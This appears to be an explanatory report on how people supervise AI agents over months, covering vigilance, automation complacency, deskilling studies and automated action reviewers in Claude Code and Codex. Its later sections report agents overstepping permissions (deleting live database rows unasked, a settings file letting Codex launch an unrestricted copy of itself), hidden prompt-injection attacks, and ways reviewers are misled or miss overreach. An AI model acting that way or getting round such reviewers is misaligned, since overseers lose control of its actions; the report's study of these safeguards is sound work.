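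Experiments show that agents can influence people. The professional analysts in Anthropic's trial usually chose the option that a coin toss had assigned to the agent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. It also cites a study of everyday advice in which such agents changed people's beliefs, at least briefly. These experiments do not show that ordinary agents change lasting preferences, such as how much comfort someone wants on a flight.

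Switching off personalisation may not prevent such changes. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a language model for advice daily over five days, with or without personalised answers. Several changes in how people interacted with the model came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. A developer could estimate the probability that the traveller would choose each type of ticket, measure how much those probabilities changed at each step, and set a maximum change for each step and for the year. However, it is hard to work out how much of a change the agent caused. If her chance of choosing business class rises from 10% to 60%, the cause could be the agent's suggestions, a better salary or a bad back, and nobody can observe how she would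 have chosen without the agent.

### Expiry dates, renewed consent and memory review

The simplest remedy for forgotten permissions is to make them expire. Since Android 11 (2020), phones have been able to automatically withdraw sensitive permissions from apps the owner has not used for a few months. But under the same rule, an agent that runs every week would keep its permissions indefinitely. *Lingering Authority* (2026) instead ties expiry to each step of the agent's work. In its example, a coding agent receives access to a second file when its task requires a change there, then loses that access when it finishes the step. The user does not have to remember to revoke anything, but the software must correctly detect when each step has ended.

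Renewed consent is more useful after a specific change than on a fixed date. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes checking whether the agent or its task has changed in a way that matters to the original permission and, if the permission still holds, how much of it the agent needs now. Good past work can earn the agent more freedom, up to a limit that its performance cannot raise. Under this scheme, connecting the shopping app in September would trigger a question about the $300 rule, but the traveller's new job would do so only if she told the agent about it.

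Phone research offers some evidence that reminders work when they contain specific information. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi and colleagues gave 23 people a tool for managing app permissions. After a week, the researchers began sending messages about how often apps had used the participants' data. Of the participants, 95% reviewed their permissions, and 58% of those who did so restricted some. The sample was small, and the messages were new to participants. If every agent sent a weekly reminder, users would come to dismiss them. Anthropic's test, which planted dangerous commands, showed how easily people approve prompts.

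An agent could also suggest narrower rules. Yan proposes that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the agent should offer a rule for that person only and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which matters because repeated approval may only reflect fatigue. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which describes a system that predicts users' decisions, concludes that users need a way to revoke permissions and correct the system's mistakes. To do either, they have to know what they have granted. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

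*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends showing users which memory entries they stated themselves and which the system inferred, and letting them set how long it keeps each one. This would help the traveller find the entry about her old employer. But *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that memory controls rely on users to notice what the system should not have kept and to correct it one entry at a time. Someone with 400 entries is unlikely to read them all every month.

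Software can do some of that work. The prototype built by Chao and colleagues checks each new piece of information to see which older memories it invalidates. This raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0% on their test. But it still succeeded less than half the time on ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about the user with its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. The system outperformed other memory systems on two tests of personalised assistance. *CAPTURE* has the agent ask the user when it can't tell whether a preference has really changed. This takes her one reply and avoids a guess that could affect months of work.

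The traveller could apply several of these ideas when she writes her rule in January. She might allow purchases of up to $300 each and $600 a month, only on the airline and hotel sites she has already connected, until 30 June. That rule would expire before her rent went up and would never extend to the shopping app. But it would still apply after she changed jobs at the start of April, so over the next three months the agent could spend up to $1,800 that her new employer would not refund.

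## What happens to attention and skill over months of use?

The Lisbon traveller's spending rule went out of date because her life changed, but her supervision can also get worse even if nothing else changes. People miss more when they watch for rare events, pay less attention to systems that usually work, and lose skills they no longer use. The first two effects appear within hours in laboratory studies. The evidence on skill comes mainly from studies of doctors and programmers, and it conflicts.

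### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to search for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for the designers of tank crews' work, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored performance completely.

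Mackworth also telephoned some participants after an hour to encourage them to try harder, and they improved sharply. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a phone call, a break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. An on-screen reminder to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help an agent's user much.

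A reviewer who catches fewer errors may have become worse at recognising them, or may only want more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to this problem since the 1960s, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell bad items from good ones as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer stops 70% of an agent's harmful actions and 10% of its harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8. If she later stops 50% and 3.5%, d′ is still 1.8, so she is as perceptive as before but slower to object. If she stops 50% of the harmful actions and still 10% of the harmless ones, d′ has fallen to 1.3, and she has become worse at telling them apart.

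Many vigilance experiments fit the first pattern, perhaps because participants learn during the session how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate show that researchers still dispute this. They also describe a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while, which lowers both rates and is hard to distinguish from the other two.

These experiments used simple displays and lasted hours, and the decline they measured differs from a decline over months because a break can reverse it. Two of their results are still relevant to long-term use. People catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. People who first practise with frequent signals also do better later, even after signals become rare, so early experience seems to shape how they watch.

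### Trusting a system that usually works

Mackworth's participants had no other task. Complacency, in the technical sense of monitoring an automated system too little, appears when people have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Their participants did some tasks by hand while an automated system checked for faults. When the system was consistently reliable, they were poor at noticing the faults it missed. They detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was.

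In a follow-up with 12 people, the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for half of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other half. Only the people with the constant system monitored it poorly. Placing the automated task in the centre of the screen did not help, so the poor monitoring was not just due to people looking elsewhere.

In their 2010 review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice or training does not remove them. Agents create the conditions in which complacency appears, because the traveller delegates her booking in order to do something else. She also has less reason to check an agent that works equally well every week than one that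 sometimes performs noticeably worse.

### Losing the skill to step in

Users who pay attention to an automated system also need the skill to intervene. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automated process may now be inexperienced at running it. She also tends to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running does.

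A programmer who delegates her coding is in a similar position. After a year she may still know exactly what a program should do, but take longer to see that a loop stops one item too early. Bainbridge argued her case without running an experiment. How much skill people lose, and how quickly, depends on the task, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this loss in people who use AI.

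### Why better agents can make supervision worse

A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so its user gets less practice at catching them. Suppose the traveller gives her agent 60 tasks a year. If it makes a serious mistake in one task in 10, she can expect about six a year. If it makes one in 100, there is a 55% chance that it will make none all year. She would then have good reason to think the agent doesn't make serious mistakes, and no experience of how it fails.

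Her catch rate would fall even if she never became tired, complacent or out of practice. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to minimise her total losses should stop an action only when the evidence against it exceeds a threshold:

β = (probability of a harmless action ÷ probability of a harmful one) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed harmful action)

The evidence is measured by how many times more likely a harmful action is to look like the one under review than a harmless action is. The rarer harmful actions are, the higher this ratio must be to justify stopping an action. The table shows the result for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, who could stop 84% of harmful actions if she accepted stopping 16% of harmless ones. It assumes that missing a harmful action is 20 times as bad for her as stopping a harmless one.

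| Share of actions that are harmful | Share of harmful actions she catches | Harmful actions missed per 10,000 actions | Harmless actions stopped per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 81 | 2,465 |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 42 | 356 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 8 | 16 |

The best agent is still the safest, since only 8 harmful actions in 10,000 get past the user, compared with 81 for the worst agent. But almost all of that safety comes from the agent, because the user prevents only about two harmful actions in 10,000, down from 919 with the worst agent.

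This becomes dangerous when the remaining mistakes are more serious than the earlier ones, for example because people now trust the agent with larger payments. If each of the best agent's mistakes cost ten times as much and she kept the same threshold, the 8 she missed would do about as much damage as the 81 she missed from the worst agent. Complacency and lost skill would lower her catch rate further.

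### What happened to endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After introducing AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval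 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which gave the centres room for other patients, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, where rates were likely to drop somewhat by chance.

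In the later period, even examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found before they had AI. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or something else may have changed that affected every examination. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

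| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss for the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

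The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their skill again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. Even if it does, someone who uses an agent every day could still have weaker skills when the agent fails and they have to step in.

Other evidence from endoscopy is mostly reassuring. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, welcomes the result but notes that it came from one centre and that the AI's developers were among the study's authors. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about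 the same data, points out that doctors without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors with it. The tool may therefore have drawn attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six people.

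*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. But a user who hands an entire job to an agent gives up much more practice than an endoscopist using AI, who still holds the camera and examines the whole bowel.

### Learning to program with AI

Experiments on programming and other kinds of learning measure skill more directly, because researchers can take the AI away and test people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that compares how studies observe AI use, covers several of these experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In a set of trials with 1,222 people in total, AI improved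 people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance afterwards by about two-fifths of the typical spread between individuals.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a study of 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their results on a supervised test taken without AI by about a quarter of the typical spread in scores, and most of the gain remained a week later.

How people used the AI may explain the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings showed a similar division. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated more may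 have been less interested or less able to begin with. If the way people used the AI caused these differences, that is a concern for people who supervise agents, because agents are meant to supply finished work.

People may also remember little of what they delegate. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one student (4%) in the other group. The students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may account for part of the gap. Someone who doesn't remember her own program will find it harder to notice when an agent's next change breaks it.

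Good results with AI can hide this loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could request AI help. Afterwards, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with, but their speed with AI consistently overstated what they could do without it.

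*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about long-term skill. Two programmers can submit equally good work even if one used AI to support her practice and the other used it to avoid practice, so an employer who looks only at finished work can't tell them apart. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of contests that ban AI. His results are consistent with those contests admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second.

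### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent do less of the searching, comparing and doubting that builds judgment, so over time they lose the skills they need to check its work. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Experts are also at risk, especially just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write in a programming language she hardly knows.

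Some of the evidence comes from people's own accounts. Some developers, for example, describe reviewing an agent's work as "stultifying". Such accounts show that the work is dull, but not how many errors people miss. They may even understate the problem, because people don't always notice their attention slipping. Some participants interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed at the time that they were checking less, and some had stayed busy with an AI without thinking about what it produced.

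Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Unlike the developers' accounts, these recordings are measurements, but they measure brain activity during writing, not the ability to spot a mistake later. The quizzes and detection rates are better evidence of lost skill, though none of them measured how well people supervise an agent.

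One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its user is expected to authorise each step of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but the Norwegian results are a reason to take the objection seriously.

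Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that they can help, but people need the abilities at risk to use an explanation, and no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The small gain from a better display in the Microsoft experiments fits this reply.

The last objection is that developers will align agents so well with what people want that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that training on tired users' approvals could make agents harder to check. But a weaker version of the objection holds, since the table of error rates shows that improving an agent can prevent far more harm than its user does, even if the agent remains imperfect.

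### When checking less makes sense

Checking less is not always a sign of decline. The participants Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a check takes two minutes, one task in 100 contains an error, and a check finds half of the errors. Each check then prevents 0.005 errors on average, so it is worth the time only if an error would be worse than losing 400 minutes, or almost seven hours. The traveller should check a $1,200 ticket but not how the agent sorted her newsletters.

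The figure of one in 100 is the weak point, because a user who has stopped checking also stops learning how often the agent fails. Her estimate can go out of date when the developer changes the model or she gives the agent a new kind of task. She might notice an obvious failure, but a silent one would not change her estimate.

Users can learn where agents fail if someone shows them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants did better after feedback on their earlier solutions, but previous experience with agents did not improve their performance. Mackworth similarly found that feedback on performance reduced the decline in vigilance. Without feedback, users may learn only that the agent seems fine, even after months of use.

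### What expertise adds

The best evidence that people can remain useful supervisors comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know which rules a script must enforce and catch the month-end case it mishandles.

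| | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after a session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned without any code | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject. Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level. A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

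Some of the link between expertise and success may come from the way Anthropic measured them. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify, and it counted passing tests as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests could therefore score higher on both. The study also measured whether people got what they wanted, not how many harmful actions they caught. Experts had more to check, because each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

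Still, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This suggests that they keep practising choosing goals and setting requirements, but get much less practice in carrying them out. If Bainbridge was right that unused skills decline, users will remain good at spotting bad plans but get worse at noticing when a good plan is badly carried out. Participants in the Microsoft studies already tended to miss this kind of error.

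### What a study over months would have to measure

None of these studies followed the same people as they supervised agents for months. Anthropic compared sessions, so its novices and experts were mostly different people. The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors, but they were using a detection aid, not supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how people's abilities change in the settings where organisations use agents.

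Such a study would need to test the same people repeatedly, with known errors planted in the agent's work. It would also need to count how often they object to good work, because a lower catch rate could mean either that they have become worse at spotting errors or that they now need stronger grounds to object. Participants should regularly do the same kind of task without the agent, to show whether their own skill has changed. A comparison group that does the work by hand would reveal changes unrelated to AI, such as the rise in patient numbers in Poland.

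The researchers would have to track the agent's error rate too. If it falls from one error in 20 tasks to one in 200 during the study, a lower catch rate could mean that users are sensibly checking less. The researchers should also ask participants how carefully they think they are checking, and compare the answers with the results to see whether people notice their own decline.

A large employer could run a study of this kind. With 100 people and five planted errors per person each month, it could measure a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% with a margin of error of about six percentage points, if each error counted as an independent test. The planted errors would have to stay rare, because people who practise with frequent signals stay better at detecting them. Planting an error in every tenth action would train the participants, so the results would overstate how many errors ordinary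 users catch.

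## Which arrangements ask less of users and catch more?

Since users miss many of an agent's mistakes, the most promising arrangements stop asking them to approve routine actions. Software limits what the agent can do, a second model checks its riskier actions, and users make a few decisions that they have time to think about. The evidence for these arrangements is uneven, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents.

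### Limits set before the agent starts

A limit works even if nobody notices a mistake. If the Lisbon traveller gives her agent a prepaid card holding $1,200, the agent can still buy a ticket for the wrong week, but it can't spend $5,000. Review makes a harmful action less likely to go ahead, and a limit reduces the damage if it does.

IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and to run risky work, such as executing code, in an isolated environment. Software should enforce the limits where possible, because an agent can lose track of an instruction, as Summer Yue's did. Developers can also make irreversible tools reversible, for example by having "delete" move a message to a bin for 30 days.

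One of IMDA's case studies applies these ideas to payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, issues a credential listing the records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives bank details. The design requires one decision a month from someone who knows the payroll, but the case study gives no error rates.

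Isolation also leaves far fewer actions to review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Limits don't prevent harm within the permitted area. An agent confined to one folder can still ruin the only copy of a report in it. Software also can't enforce many of the rules people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with its built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators confirmed only about a third of its matches, which would put the true share nearer 6%. The permission rules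 can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for instance, because they don't inspect what files contain.

Maintaining the limits takes work too. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Frustrated users may then remove the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another, unrestricted copy of itself.

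Most users can't build these limits themselves. Developers have to provide the sandbox, and outside services have to offer access keys for a single project or account. An employer can then set the limits for its staff. At home, the traveller's main options are connecting fewer accounts and using a payment card with a low limit.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, any rules the user has set that forbid an action or require approval apply before this check. If no such rule applies, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can usually inspect and reverse the changes. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

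It works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons at length before deciding. On ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also allowed some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged, which raised the share of real cases of overreach that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

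Even with so few false alarms, most blocked actions could be harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 83% of them. It would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If each block produced a prompt, users would soon learn that most warnings were wrong.

Auto mode therefore sends Claude the reason for a block, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the refusal. Claude can also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Referring actions to the user helps only if the user decides well. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer referred to them.

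The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into allowing an action, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hidden instructions. But if the agent tries to cancel a computing job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

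Consent is harder to judge than danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

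Auto mode's miss rate in outside tests has ranged from 7% to 81%. The lowest rate was for synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an early version deliberately vague requests and found that it missed 81% of overreaching actions.

Auto mode has nevertheless spread quickly. It became the default for most individual and team plans in Claude Code in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The safety data published with the announcement covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer handles an inbox or a hotel booking.

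### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in everyday use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

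Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some people choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every tool call himself when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them.

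The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

The scoring could favour auto mode too. Auto mode's reviewer tends to fail by wrongly assuming the user consented, and the model that scored the sessions also had to judge what the user had asked for. If both models made the same mistake, the scorer would have classed some of the reviewer's failures as harm the user requested.

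A proper trial would randomly assign willing users to a mode and have graders examine a sample of all their sessions without knowing which mode each one used. Until someone runs one, the comparison gives reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm auto mode prevents.

### OpenAI's equivalent

Codex's Auto-review also has a model review requests instead of the user, but mainly when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that this changes who reviews a request and gives the agent no new permissions.

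| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing inside the project | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

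In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed review. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

The low number of refusals doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate, just as users' high approval rate doesn't show they are careless. Better evidence is that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from different cases, so the two results don't show which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't protect against a model that hides its aims or does harm inside the sandbox.

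Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same attacks, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that gap came from the agents, not their reviewers. With no reviewer and no permission prompts, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by about 70%, although the sandbox may account for some of that reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the results may be out of date.

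### Fewer and larger decisions

If an agent produces 150 permission prompts in a working day and the user spends 20 seconds on each, she spends 50 minutes approving actions, with little time to think about any of them. If she instead makes five decisions and spends three minutes on each, she needs only 15 minutes in total and has nine times as long for each decision.

Reviewing five actions instead of 150 catches more only if the five are well chosen. Suppose one of the 150 is harmful. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, while the volunteers who saw the clearest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped 76% of malicious requests. If the user does as well as the testers on 150 prompts and as well as the volunteers on five, the shorter list needs more than about an 18% chance of including the harmful action to catch it more often. Five actions chosen at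 random would have a 3% chance.

Choosing which actions to review by their consequences should do much better than that. Anthropic estimates that one tool call in 125 is irreversible, which implies only one or two such actions in 150 calls. The user could review those, along with the plan and any large payment, and still make no more than five decisions. IMDA suggests letting users edit the plan before the agent starts, since they can't correct it if they can only answer "yes" or "no".

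Osmani (2026) recommends in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that, before a run, engineers agree on the goal, what is outside its scope, the agent's permissions, a budget, a measurable stopping point and the evidence that will show the work is done. For the traveller, the evidence could be the organisers' dates beside the dates on the ticket. He warns against accepting the agent's summary in place of such evidence.

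Writing all this down also takes effort. Passi and Singh watched laboratory researchers debate how much of a scientific method to specify in advance. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but was more expensive to run with detailed ones. A user who has to spell out every step loses much of the benefit of delegating.

Approving a plan won't catch mistakes the agent makes in carrying it out, such as failing to scroll down a page. A rule about irreversible actions won't catch an unnoticed error that spreads through a hundred reversible ones. The automated reviewer and a check of the finished work have to catch these errors.

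Some companies that use auto mode still reserve certain decisions for people. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Yet engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let Claude send messages to other people without his approval. These examples come from satisfied customers on Anthropic's own site, so they don't show how often such limits prevent harm.

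### Support for people who still review

An organisation can reasonably slow down each decision when reviewers have only a few to make. IMDA suggests requiring people to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If each justification takes 30 seconds, writing them adds two and a half minutes to five decisions but 75 minutes to 150. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals supports the general idea, since people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to make their own choice first. However, the participants weren't supervising an agent. A tired reviewer might also paste in the same justification every time.

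Rotation suits organisations where people review a continuous stream of requests. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, so two reviewers could alternate every 30 minutes. But each would need time to learn what happened during the other's shift. For a single long task, one reviewer may work better, with the agent paused during breaks.

Training should be specific to the agent. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters that its agents may misinterpret unusual career paths or miss details of communication style. Reviewers then know where to look, which they wouldn't learn from a general warning to stay alert. Tencent's coding agent also helps reviewers by explaining complicated commands, including any side effects, in plain language. Neither case study measures whether people catch more errors as a result.

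IMDA also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from other reviewers'. Rejection rates are as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rate, and if managers set a target for them, reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless actions. Very short response times are more useful, because someone who approves a 200-word email in two seconds hasn't read it. A five-minute response doesn't show careful review, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

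These measures can help an organisation choose which reviewers to test, and a seeded test can then show whether they catch errors. It takes many planted errors to show that someone is reliable. A reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would need to catch about 60 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 5%. The organisation could pool results across a team to learn whether its arrangements work, and give each person feedback on the errors they missed.

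Employers can provide the time, training and tests, but a traveller at home has no manager to organise them. Developers could offer her an optional practice mode with planted mistakes. It would have to be clearly separate from her bookings, or she might cancel a real flight, thinking it was a test.

### What developers and deployers owe the user

Passi and Singh argue that users should not have to make up for products and workplaces that prevent effective oversight. They ask developers to do three things:

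- **Connect results to the work behind them.** A user who clicks on part of the output should see the steps and reasons that produced it.
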